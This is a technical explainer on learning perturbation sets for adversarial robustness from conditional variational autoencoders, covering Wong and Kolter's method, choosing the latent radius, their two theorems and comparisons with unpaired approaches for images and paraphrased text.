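# Learned perturbation sets from conditional generative models, for images and for text

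## What is a perturbation set, and why would one learn it from data?

A perturbation set is the set of changed versions of an input that a classifier should label the same way as the original. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and if it labels a photograph "frog", it should give the same label to that photograph with fog added. The set is usually written S(x), where x is the original input. Most defences that offer any guarantee need an explicit formula for S(x), which is hard to write for changes such as fog, evening light, or a rephrased question. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, proposed learning the set from examples of inputs before and after a change. Their experiments used only images.

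### Attacks, robust accuracy and certificates

Neural networks that classify images well can fail on inputs almost indistinguishable from ones they get right. An adversarial example is a changed input that someone has picked because the classifier gets it wrong, and picking one is an optimisation problem. Let h be the classifier, y the correct label, and ℓ a loss function, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from y. The attacker then tries to

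maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

The robustness problem is meaningless unless the perturbation set S(x) limits how an adversary may change the input x. An adversary without limits could replace an image of a frog with one of a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. A threat model specifies which changes an adversary may make, and here that amounts to choosing S(x).

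Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem inside the training objective. With θ for the parameters of the classifier, their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(h_θ(x′), y) ],

where E is the average over the data. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, then by definition no allowed change fools the classifier there. For a neural network nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent: small steps that raise the loss, with a correction that pulls the input back into the set whenever a step leaves it. Training on the inputs that this search turns up goes by the name of adversarial training.

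Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier correctly labels every member of the perturbation set. In practice, researchers report accuracy under a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues reported 89% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Such figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find failures that the first one missed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not rule out isolated points of much higher loss.

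A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known error probability, that the classifier's answer is constant over a whole set or stable under a distribution of changes. Certification methods may fail on inputs where the classifier is robust, so the certified share of inputs can be lower than the robust share. This share depends on the perturbation set S(x), so a certificate over a set that leaves out fog doesn't guarantee robustness to it.

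### Where a norm ball fits badly

The standard choice of set is a norm ball,

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

Here x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, δ is a list of changes to them, and ε caps the size of δ. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any one number, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean length. Such a ball is exact and easy to search, but it was always something of a stand-in. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captures perceptual similarity between images, and left more comprehensive notions of that similarity to future research.

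In a post that accompanies the paper, Locus Lab uses a single CIFAR10 frog as its worked example, in fog and under eleven other corruptions. The corruptions follow *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which provides programs that degrade clean images in standard ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brightness runs from 0 to 1, that every pixel of the frog picture lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and that fog lightens the darkest pixels by 0.3. A ball around the clean picture with p = ∞ and the common radius of 8/255 (roughly 0.03) is far too small to contain the foggy one. A ball of radius 0.3 can contain it, but also contains a uniform grey square of brightness 0.5. The ball of the same radius around a truck photographed in the same range of brightness contains that square too, so no classifier can label every image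 in the first ball a frog and every image in the second a truck.

Some changes that a norm ball captures badly can be described by a formula. A single angle describes a rotation, for example. Changes in weather, lighting and viewing angle usually have no such formula, and Locus Lab observes that work on realistic attacks has tended either to leave the adversary unconstrained or to have people pick out the reasonable examples. These attacks fool classifiers, but they have no well-defined S(x), so there is no basis for a certificate.

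Drawing a ball around an input works no better for sentences than for images. A network first turns a sentence into an embedding, a vector that is supposed to lie near the vectors of sentences with similar meanings, and one can draw a ball around that vector. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The user may type "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", and the correct response is the same each time. Small balls around the embeddings of known questions are easier to certify, but they contain the embeddings of few or no other real sentences, so the certificate covers hardly anything a user would write. Larger balls are harder to certify, and most of the space they add corresponds to no sentence. They may also include sentences with a different meaning that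 the embedding has misplaced.

### A ball of latent vectors

Wong and Kolter keep the ball and move it. Their learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

The latent vector z is a list of k numbers, and training determines what they control. The function g is a conditional generator, a neural network that takes x and z and returns a changed version of x. One value of z might put the frog in thin fog, and another might add motion blur. The condition ‖z‖ ≤ ε restricts z to a ball around zero, called the latent ball, and S(x) is the set of everything g produces from x as z ranges over that ball. If g(z, x) = x + z, then S(x) is the ordinary norm ball around x.

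Learned perturbation sets are attractive because existing tools still work with them. An attacker can search over z instead of pixel changes, taking gradient steps inside the latent ball to maximise ℓ(h(g(z, x)), y), and certification methods for norm balls apply there too. The outputs may be far from x in pixel distance even when z stays within its bound.

A proof that the classifier's answer is constant over the latent ball covers only the outputs of g, and whether those outputs resemble real fog must be tested empirically. Choosing a radius also remains difficult. A larger ε lets the set capture more of the real changes but risks including some that never occur. This trade-off made the pixel ball unworkable, but it should be milder here, since a well-trained generator changes an image in the ways its training examples changed, whereas a larger pixel ball admits every combination of pixel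 changes up to the new limit.

To train g, Wong and Kolter need pairs (x, x̃) in which x̃ is a changed version of x, such as a photograph and its foggy copy. The changes need not be adversarial, so one can collect pairs by observing inputs before and after a change, without attacking a classifier. The generator g is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a model that learns to reproduce x̃ given x.

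### Learning variation without pairs

Two other groups were learning sets of image changes at about the same time, and neither used pairs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind described one approach in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2019). They started from StyleGAN, an existing image generator whose latent vectors control an image at several scales. For faces, the coarse scales control features such as pose, and the fine scales mainly control the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues assumed that the fine part is irrelevant to the label. Given a real face, they first searched for latent vectors from which StyleGAN reproduces it. They then kept the coarse part fixed, swapped in fine parts from randomly generated faces, and adjusted these by gradient steps, looking for a version that the classifier got wrong.

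Training on the results of a search for bad cases raised a smile detector's accuracy from 90.22% to 92.29%, removing about a fifth of its errors. Random swaps without the search raised it only to 90.36%. The gap was much wider in an experiment on coloured digits, where 99.9% of StyleGAN's training examples were red. A simple linear classifier scored 85.00% when trained with the search and 53.56% when trained with random swaps. Random sampling rarely produced the green and blue digits on which the classifier failed, but the search found them. This is a fair argument for having a set that one can search, whatever its source.

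The weak point is the assumption that a representation can cleanly separate what matters to the label from what does not. Gowal and colleagues themselves write that finding such a representation is "rarely possible", because people do not always know which variations should affect the label. Wong and Kolter add that the set rests on a random approximation, and that it is not obvious what the set contains. A practitioner who cares about fog cannot specify fog as the perturbation with this method.

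Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, came closer to Wong and Kolter, who describe the work as concurrent and the most similar to their own. Their central object is a model of natural variation G(x, δ), which turns a traffic sign in sunshine into a traffic sign in snow, with δ controlling whether the result is a dusting or a blizzard. All the images that G can make from one x form what they call a learned image manifold,

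B(x) = {x′ : x′ = G(x, δ) for some δ in Δ}.

Apart from the letters this is the learned perturbation set, with a box Δ (eight-dimensional in many of their models) in place of the latent ball. The difference lies in how G learns. Robey and colleagues collect one pile of sunny images, A, and another of snowy images, B, with no requirement that any sign appear in both. They then look for parameters θ that

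minimise d(P_B, G_θ#(P_A × P_Δ)),

where P_A and P_B are the distributions of the two piles, P_Δ is a simple distribution over δ, d is a distance between distributions, and the # denotes the distribution that results from feeding random sunny images and random δ through G. Put plainly, the artificial snow scenes should be statistically hard to tell from the real ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested on corrupted versions of it, Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points over baseline methods.

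That objective does not require the model to preserve an image's content. A model that turned every stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and every speed-limit sign into a snowy stop sign, could match the distribution of snowy images perfectly if the two signs were equally common. The architecture discourages this. It is an image-to-image translation system called MUNIT, which encodes an image's content separately from its conditions and is meant to vary only the conditions. Robey and colleagues show galleries of convincing outputs, but the data do not determine which snowy image corresponds to which sunny one.

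### What pairs buy and what they cost

Pairs solve this problem because g is trained to produce the particular x̃ that goes with each x, so it doesn't have to infer which features to leave unchanged. Whoever collects the pairs decides which variation the set will capture. Pairs also make the set testable. For a pair kept out of training, one can search the latent ball for the output nearest to x̃ and measure the distance between them. Unpaired images don't allow this check. Wong and Kolter claim on these grounds that their sets can be more targeted and more complex. The claim is plausible, but they support it by argument. Their main comparison on image corruptions includes norm-ball training and generic data augmentation, but neither of the two rival methods.

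The difficulty is collecting paired images. For the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich this takes almost no effort, since one runs a program on a clean image and keeps both copies. They meant their benchmark for testing networks and advised against training on it, and Wong and Kolter acknowledge that they depart from this advice. Real lighting takes more work. Wong and Kolter took their lighting pairs from *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues, 2019), which used a motor-controlled flash to bounce light into each scene from different directions and covered about a thousand scenes with 25 lightings each. Weather pairs may be impractical to collect, because someone would have to photograph the same sign in the same scene in sun and in snow, and Robey and colleagues chose unpaired data with this case in mind. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms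 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), later took up certified robustness to real-world shifts. Its work on language models concerns jailbreaking, the design of prompts that draw objectionable content out of a model, rather than rewording.

Rewordings are plentiful, since people and machines produce them all the time, but it is hard to know whether a rewording keeps the meaning of the original. Images can be easier to check. Hendrycks and Dietterich add fog to a photograph with a standard procedure called the diamond-square algorithm, and a frog in the photograph is still there unless the fog is thick enough to hide it. Because the process is known, nobody has to inspect the result before accepting it as a changed version of the original. Paraphrases are not made by a comparable process. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user writes "i really like too chat to a human.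 are you one?", and the language model Vicuna rewords this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The second sentence is fluent and on the same topic, but it no longer asks whether the speaker is human. Keeping it out of the training pairs requires a judgement about meaning, so before anyone can learn S(x) for a sentence, someone has to decide what counts as the same meaning and who or what will judge it.

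## How does a conditional generator turn a latent ball into a set of perturbed images?

The generator g is one of three networks that Wong and Kolter train together as a conditional variational autoencoder. The other two determine which latent vectors go with which image. After training, they choose a radius ε, which requires most of the judgement. To get the perturbation set of any new image, they take the ball of radius ε around zero, shift and stretch it to suit the image, and pass every point through the generator.

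### Three networks and one objective

The encoder takes a clean picture of a frog, x, and its foggy copy, x̃, and returns a normal distribution over latent vectors, q(z | x̃, x), with a mean and a standard deviation for each of the k numbers in z. The prior network returns the same kind of distribution, p(z | x), from the clean picture alone. The decoder is the generator g, conditioned on the clean picture. Because the condition is a whole picture, rather than a label such as "frog" as in most CVAEs, the decoder only has to learn how to alter that picture. Locus Lab says this is why the outputs avoid the blurriness that variational autoencoders are known for.

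For each pair, training maximises

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where E averages over latent vectors z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x̃ | x), the log of the probability density that the model gives to the foggy frog once it has the clean one.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Wong and Kolter model x̃ as the decoder's output plus normal noise of variance 1 in every pixel value, so log p(x̃ | z, x) equals −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² plus a constant, and a higher value means a smaller squared error. The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

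The KL penalty is needed because the encoder's input includes the foggy frog, which is also the picture the decoder has to produce. Without the penalty, training could place the code for each foggy picture far from the region that the prior network predicts from x. The decoder could still reconstruct the picture from that code, but someone who had only the clean frog would not know where to look for it. The penalty keeps the codes near the predicted region. If it is too heavy, the encoder's distribution matches the prior's, z carries no information about fog or blur, and the decoder can at best output an average of all the corruptions.

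For normal distributions the penalty has a simple form. Let μ(x, x̃) be the encoder's mean, let μ(x) and σ(x) be the prior's mean and standard deviation, and define

u(x, x̃) = (μ(x, x̃) − μ(x)) / σ(x),

dividing coordinate by coordinate. This is the gap between the two means, counted in prior standard deviations. Then

KL = ½‖u(x, x̃)‖² + ½ Σⱼ (rⱼ − 1 − log rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the encoder's variance divided by the prior's in coordinate j. The sum vanishes when the variances agree. The first part grows with the square of the code's length, so training will use a long code only where it reduces the reconstruction error enough to pay for itself.

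Wong and Kolter multiply the KL term by a weight. For the CIFAR10 corruptions, the weight rises from 0 to 0.01 over the first 400 of 1,000 passes through the data. For lighting, it rises to 1, and at the highest image resolution they raise it to 10 to keep the samples looking reasonable. With a weight of 0.01, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The weight also affects how far out the codes lie, and therefore the size of the final set.

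### Reading the set off the trained model

A new picture comes without an x̃, so the encoder has no further role in generating changed versions. Locus Lab's code for the generator has three steps. It runs the prior network on x to get μ(x) and σ(x), computes z = u·σ(x) + μ(x) for a chosen vector u, and decodes z together with x. The learned perturbation set is what these steps produce from a ball of u:

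S(x) = {g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}.

The shorter formula {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε} describes the same set, with the first two steps folded into g.

The ball in u is the same for every image, which suits existing tools for attack and certification. In the coordinates of z, the ball becomes an ellipsoid whose centre and proportions depend on the image. Suppose k = 2 and the prior network returns μ(x) = (1, 0) and σ(x) = (0.5, 2) for some image. The ball of radius 1 then becomes an ellipse centred at (1, 0) that extends 0.5 to either side in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, verified classifiers over sets of exactly this form. They point out that, because σ(x) scales the ball, the same bound means different things for different images and for different trained generators. A radius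 of 0.5 under one CVAE therefore cannot be compared directly with a radius of 0.5 under another.

One benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) tests verification software on this construction. It joins a generator trained on sheared MNIST digits to a digit classifier, and the software must prove that the classifier is correct on every image the generator produces from a latent ball centred on the prior network's mean.

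The same latent ball and decoder also define a probability distribution over perturbed images. To sample from it, one draws u from a standard normal distribution truncated at radius ε, so that u is never longer than ε, and decodes it as before. Formally, the model then adds the pixel noise from the training objective, but Locus Lab's code uses the decoder's output as the sample. These samples can serve as extra training images.

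Random draws and real encodings can lie in different parts of the ball. The lighting model has a 256-dimensional latent space, where a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution has a length close to √256 = 16. Wong and Kolter's radius for that model is 17, but half of the real encodings lie within 7.35 of the centre, so a typical random draw is more than twice as far out as a typical encoding. Part of the gap arises because the encodings' lengths are measured from the encoder's means alone, without the spread around them. Still, random sampling almost never reaches the central part of the ball, where the means of most real lighting changes lie.

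### Choosing the radius

Wong and Kolter set the radius from pairs (xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) that they kept out of training:

ε = maxᵢ ‖u(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ)‖.

This gives the smallest ball that contains the encoder's mean for every validation pair. In Locus Lab's demonstration with one frog and twelve corruptions, the longest of the twelve codes has length 10.58, which the post rounds up to a radius of 11. The demonstration reuses its training pairs for this step, but the post advises against this in general because a radius fitted to the training set may be too small for new images.

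An invented example with a two-dimensional latent space shows the calculation. In the last row, someone has mistakenly paired a clean picture of a horse with the foggy copy of a different horse.

| Pair | Prior mean | Prior s.d. | Encoder mean | u | Length of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, motion blur | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| Truck, fog | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 |
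| Ship, frost | (0, −1) | (1, 0.5) | (−1.8, 0.2) | (−1.8, 2.4) | 3.0 |
| Horse, wrong copy | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 10.0 |

The first three pairs give ε = 3. The fourth raises it to 10, and the area of the ball grows elevenfold. Since all images share the ball, a single bad pair enlarges the perturbation set of every image. A long code may also come from a correct pair with an unusual change, and we cannot tell from the maximum which kind of pair produced it.

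Wong and Kolter deliberately accept a generous radius. They argue that a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, because a small set underspecifies the threat model by leaving out changes an adversary could make. This holds as long as the extra images still deserve the label of x, since a classifier that withstands the large ball also withstands every smaller one inside it. If some of the images don't deserve that label, robustness would require the classifier to mislabel them. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the extra changes can be "both beneficial and unwanted", and their lighting experiments include a mild case of the unwanted kind. When they searched the full ball of radius 17 for lightings that defeat a model, some of the results began to cast dark shadows that obscured the objects in the scene.

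The maximum also depends on the number of validation pairs. For CIFAR10, Wong and Kolter held out one image in fifty, or 1,000 images with twelve corrupted copies each. If new images come from the same source, the chance that any of a new image's twelve codes is longer than all the validation codes is at most 1 in 1,001. The test results are consistent with this: the longest code was 26.61, within the radius of 28. In a variant trained on pairs of corrupted images, the radius was also 28 but the longest test code was 29.57, so a few real changes can fall outside the radius.

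A quantile is less sensitive to odd pairs. *A Deep Generative Learning Approach for Two-stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2024) studies decisions that must hold up under every scenario in a set, and it too obtains the set by decoding a latent ball. Its method encodes a batch of calibration data, sorts the codes by length, and sets the radius to a length far enough up the list that, at a chosen confidence level, the ball should contain a new case with at least a chosen probability. In the example above, using the third of the four lengths would bring ε back to 3. This deliberately leaves some real cases outside the ball, which is harmless if they are mistakes in the data, but on the CIFAR10 corruptions most of them would not be mistakes.

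### What a radius of 28 contains

The CIFAR10 model learned twelve corruptions at once, all at the benchmark's highest severity level. A quarter of the codes lie within 2.7 of the centre, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The rest lie between 10.2 and the full radius of 28, which is about seven times the median distance.

Wong and Kolter found that each of the twelve corruption types occupies its own range of code lengths. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and jpeg compression, but leaves out fog, snow, frost, glass blur and elastic distortion. A quantile rule that cut the radius to 10.2 would drop a quarter of the codes, removing weather and distortion but no defocus blur, motion blur or jpeg compression.

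Severity cannot explain the ordering, since all twelve corruptions were at the same level. Wong and Kolter do not offer an explanation, but the form of the KL penalty suggests one. Defocus blur and jpeg compression are fixed operations, so the decoder can compute the result from x once the code identifies the operation. Motion blur adds little more than a direction. Snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion each apply a random pattern to the picture, and the code has to describe that pattern for the decoder to reproduce it. A code of length 28 adds ½ · 28² = 392 to the KL divergence, or about 3.9 to the training objective after weighting by 0.01, while a code of median length adds less than 0.1 to the objective. The more random detail a change contains, the larger the penalty that better reconstruction can offset. If this explanation is right, latent length measures how much information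 the generator needs about a change, rather than how much the change alters the picture or how hard it makes the picture to recognise.

Because of this ordering, a user can roughly control which corruptions the set includes by changing the radius. Shrinking the ball to radius 5 leaves roughly only blur and compression. A user can't select fog alone, because a ball that reaches the fog codes also contains everything nearer to the centre. The ball also contains blends of corruptions. Moving through the latent space from fog to defocus blur to pixelation produces intermediate images, including some that no single program in the corruption benchmark would make.

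### One changed copy per image

Collecting pairs takes the most work in this method, so it matters how many changed copies each image needs. Wong and Kolter tested this on MNIST, using simple changes they could generate at will. They rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees either way, scaled it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed it at random in a larger frame. They trained one CVAE on fresh random copies throughout, a second on one fixed copy of each digit, and a third on five fixed copies of each.

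To compare the three, Wong and Kolter searched for the nearest output to each changed digit in the test set. The approximation error is the squared error that remains after this search. For the model with one copy, the encoder's mean gives an error of 0.28, and fifty gradient steps of search from there reduce it to 0.10. They also measured the average error of random draws from the set, and the over-approximation error, which is the largest distance between the real changed example and any member that a search could find. The radius was 14 in all three cases.

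| Copies of each digit | Approximation error | Average error of random draws | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| Five | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

With one copy per digit, the learned set comes as close to real changes as it does with an unlimited supply, but its random draws land farther from the real example and its most distant members lie farther out. Five copies remove these differences, and Wong and Kolter conclude that not many samples are needed in this setting.

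This setting makes it easier to learn from a single perturbed copy of each digit. One copy of each training digit still gives 59,000 pairs, which densely cover the range of angles, sizes and positions. A rotation learned from a 3 also applies unchanged to a 7. The decoder also contains five spatial transformers, modules built to rotate, scale and shift an image, so the model only had to learn how to set them from the latent vector. The result is good evidence that training data need not include every variation of every input. It is much weaker evidence that this holds for changes for which nobody can build the right module in advance, or for changes that make sense for one input but not another.

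## What should a learned set satisfy, and what has been proved?

The construction does not ensure that a learned set contains real fog, or that it excludes images that fog could not produce. Wong and Kolter proposed two properties that a learned set should have, and proved that a well-trained CVAE has both to a degree that depends on its training loss. For their CIFAR10 model, the constants in those proofs are too large to guarantee much about the set they used, so the evidence for that set comes from measurements.

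### Two properties

Both properties concern a single pair (x, x̃). Let d be a distance between images, such as mean squared error. A perturbation set S(x) has the necessary subset property at approximation error at most δ if

there is an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ.

The set must contain a close copy of the real foggy frog image. The set of all possible images satisfies this requirement with δ = 0 for every pair, as Locus Lab points out, so the requirement is not enough on its own.

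The sufficient likelihood property applies to the version of the set from which one can sample. Let p_ε be a distribution over the latent ball, and let p_θ, with θ = g(z, x), be the density of the decoder's output plus pixel noise. The set has the property at likelihood at least δ if

E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ δ,

where E averages over z drawn from p_ε. Here δ is a likelihood, so a larger value is better.

Despite their names, the two properties are not the two halves of an if-and-only-if condition. The first resembles one half, in that if x̃ is a real change, the set contains x̃ or something near it. But the second does not require everything in the set to be a real change. "Sufficient" only means that sampling produces the real example with enough likelihood. If someone altered a good generator so that a random half of its draws for the frog were trucks, the expected likelihood of the foggy frog would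 fall by half. On a CIFAR10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, adding 0.00045 to the mean squared error of every draw would lower the likelihood just as much.

So neither property requires label preservation. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) studies when robust training on generated images can match training on real ones. It includes label preservation as a separate condition, requiring that the perturbation set of a realistic image contain no images with conflicting labels. The proof needs this condition because no classifier can bring the worst-case loss to zero over a set whose images should have different labels.

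Wu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They accept that a formal guarantee over a learned set is only as good as the generator, but when their verification fails, it produces a counterexample image that a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This check is available only when verification fails. If a proof succeeds over a frog's set that includes a truck, the classifier labels that truck a frog, and no counterexample reveals the mistake.

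### Theorem 1: a good point inside the ball

The first theorem connects the training objective to the necessary subset property. Wong and Kolter assume that training has brought both terms of the objective to certain thresholds,

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ R and KL(q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x)) ≤ ½ Σᵢ Kᵢ,

where E averages over the encoder's distribution and ½Kᵢ bounds the KL divergence in latent coordinate i. Because the assumption treats the terms separately, it does not matter that training gave the KL term a weight of 0.01.

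Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and let ρ be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. Then there is a vector u with

‖u‖ ≤ ε and ‖g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ,

where

ε = Bρ + √(Σᵢ Kᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values, and B is the largest ratio of the encoder's standard deviation to the prior's that the KL bounds allow in any coordinate. B equals √t, where t is the solution above 1 of t − log t = 1 + maxᵢ Kᵢ.

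The proof first shows that at least one draw near the encoder's mean has a small reconstruction error. With normal pixel noise, the assumption on R means that the squared error, averaged over the encoder's draws, is at most e = −2R − m log 2π. Each draw is the encoder's mean plus v times its standard deviations, where v is standard normal and has length at most ρ with probability 1 − α. If every draw with v in that range had an error above e/(1 − α), the average over all draws would exceed e. So at least one of them has an error of at most e/(1 − α), which is 2e when α = 0.5.

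The proof must still show that this point is near the prior's mean, because only the prior is available for a new picture. Measured in the prior's standard deviations, the distance is at most the length of v after rescaling, which is at most Bρ, plus the gap between the two means, which is at most √(Σᵢ Kᵢ). So when the KL divergence is small, the good point lies in a ball that can be computed from x alone.

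At this step, the paper's appendix mistakenly omits the factor ½ from the KL assumption and from the KL formula in the proof of Lemma 3, which bounds the gap between the means. The derivation in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (2026) confirms that the factor belongs there. For two normals with equal variances and means one standard deviation apart, the KL divergence is ½, so Lemma 3 as printed would limit u², the squared gap in prior standard deviations, to ½, although it is 1. With the factor restored, if KL ≤ ½K in one coordinate and r is again the ratio of the variances, then u² + (r − 1 − log r) ≤ K. Since neither part can be negative, u² ≤ K and r − log r ≤ K + 1. The proof uses these two bounds, so Theorem 1 holds as stated in the main text.

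### How large is the radius for CIFAR10?

Wu and colleagues say the theorem provides a latent code whose length and error lie below "two small constants" that depend on the CVAE's loss, and Robey repeats this description in his thesis. Putting the published averages for the CIFAR10 model into the formula gives a rough check of this description. Wong and Kolter do not make this calculation, and it is only indicative because the theorem applies to single pairs, whose KL divergences vary.

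The model has 500 latent dimensions, so with α = 0.5 the radius ρ is about 22.3. The KL divergence averages 69.3 on the test set, which makes Σᵢ Kᵢ about 138.6 and its square root about 11.8. B cannot be less than 1, so

ε ≥ 22.3 + 11.8 ≈ 34.

This already exceeds 28, the radius that Wong and Kolter used. The true figure is higher, because B equals 1 only if the KL divergence is zero. For a given total divergence, B is smallest when the divergence is spread evenly over the 500 coordinates, which makes B about 1.39 and ε about 43. If ten coordinates carried all the divergence, B would be about 4.2 and ε about 106.

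Changing α doesn't solve the problem. Even with B set to 1, reducing ε to 28 would require a ρ of about 16. A ball of that size contains less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the normal distribution's probability, and the error bound δ would grow accordingly. With α = 0.5, the theorem covers the radius of 28 only for pairs whose KL divergence is at most about 5.5.

A radius of 34 is also large for this latent space, where nearly all random draws have lengths between 20 and 25. But the error bound δ is small, at about 0.0011 per pixel value, because the decoder's mean squared error on the encoder's draws is 0.00057. For a typical CIFAR10 pair, the theorem therefore guarantees that some point in a ball considerably larger than the one in use decodes to a very close copy of the real corrupted picture.

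None of this shows that the ball of radius 28 misses real corruptions. Wong and Kolter chose that radius to contain the encoder's means, while in the theorem a good point may lie anywhere within ρ of a mean.

### Two changes to one picture

Wong and Kolter also consider the limit of perfect training. As R approaches its maximum of −½ m log 2π and every Kᵢ approaches 0, ε approaches ρ and δ approaches 0. They note that practical VAEs cannot reach these limits because the encoder's distribution only approximates the true one. A more basic obstacle would remain even with a better encoder.

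Suppose the data contain a foggy copy and a blurred copy of the same frog picture. If the KL divergence is zero for both pairs, the latent vector z carries no information about which copy to produce. To reconstruct both copies perfectly, the decoder would have to output both the foggy frog and the blurred frog for practically every z. This is possible only if the two copies are identical, in which case the learned set is a single picture. If they differ, the decoder's best output is their average, which leaves a squared error for each copy of a quarter of the squared distance between them.

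Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, give the general form of this trade-off for variational autoencoders. Let the rate be the average KL divergence, and let the distortion be the average of −log p for the reconstructed data. The information that the latent vector carries about the data then satisfies

entropy of the data − distortion ≤ information ≤ rate.

For discrete data at zero distortion, the rate must be at least the entropy. The same reasoning applies to the changed versions of one fixed picture. If a picture of a frog has twelve distinct, equally common corruptions, and the latent vector determines which one the decoder outputs, the KL divergence must average at least log 12, or about 2.5. Random patterns such as snow raise this minimum. The limit in Theorem 1 therefore applies to sets with one member. Any model that has learned several changes needs a larger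 radius.

A good value of the objective doesn't guarantee a useful latent vector either. Alemi and colleagues trained a model with the standard objective on toy data whose true latent variable carried 0.5 units of information. The model reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was 0.0002. When they set the rate to 0.5 and minimised the distortion, the model recovered the true structure. The first model didn't need its latent vector because its decoder was flexible enough to represent the whole distribution by itself. Decoders for text can also be this flexible, unlike a decoder that adds independent noise to each pixel.

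### Theorem 2: the average draw

The second theorem concerns random draws from the latent ball. Under the same assumptions, with u drawn from a standard normal distribution truncated at radius ρ,

E‖g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x) − x̃‖² ≤ δH,

where δ is the error bound from Theorem 1. The extra factor is a product over latent coordinates, H = H₁ · H₂ · … · H_k. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the smallest and largest ratios of the encoder's standard deviation to the prior's that Kᵢ allows. Then

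Hᵢ = bᵢ exp(max(C₁, C₂)),

C₁ = (bᵢ² − 1)ρ² − Kᵢ,

C₂ = ((1 − aᵢ²)ρ² + 2ρ√Kᵢ + Kᵢ) / aᵢ².

Training controls the average error over the encoder's distribution. The proof uses this to bound the average error over the prior, by bounding the ratio of the two densities. For two normals with different means, this ratio grows without limit in the tails, but truncating to the ball keeps it at most H. The prior's average error is therefore at most H/(1 − α) times the encoder's.

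A bound on the average error yields a bound on the likelihood, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

E[p_θ(x̃)] ≥ (2π)^(−m/2) exp(−½ δH).

This bound is too large to be useful for the CIFAR10 model. With the same averages as before and the KL divergence spread evenly, each C₂ is about 720 and H has more than 150,000 digits, so δH is far larger than the difference between any two pictures. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the second bound is exponentially larger than the first. They regard a gap as partly desirable, because a set with a very small average error would leave little room for variety. That is a fair reason for a gap, but hardly for one this large. The theorem does show that the average error shrinks with the reconstruction error if the KL terms stay fixed.

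### Members far from any real example

Neither theorem limits the over-approximation error, in symbols

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of ‖x̃ − g(u·σ(x) + μ(x), x)‖².

Wong and Kolter show with a one-dimensional example why training cannot be relied on to keep it low. Their function is a narrow triangular spike at zero,

s(z) = a − a³|z| for |z| ≤ 1/a², and s(z) = 0 elsewhere.

Here s(z) represents the error of the picture that the decoder produces from z. The spike has height a and total width 2/a², so its area is 1/a. For a = 100, the largest error is 100, but the average error over a standard normal z is only about 0.004. About one random draw in 12,500 lands on the spike, so training and sampling may never reveal the bad picture, even though it belongs to the set. Raising a lowers the average error and raises the maximum.

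This contradicts an informal claim in the post accompanying the paper. Locus Lab describes the two properties as a lower and an upper bound on the set, and argues that sufficient likelihood keeps the set from containing "too much" because the set must assign high likelihood to real data in expectation. But a condition that holds in expectation only limits how often sampling produces a bad picture, and an adversary can choose a bad picture from the set without sampling.

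The CIFAR10 ball has radius 28 in 500 dimensions, so almost all of its volume lies more than 25 from the center. Only about one random draw in ten thousand falls that far out. We therefore learn very little from samples about most of the latent vectors an attacker may choose.

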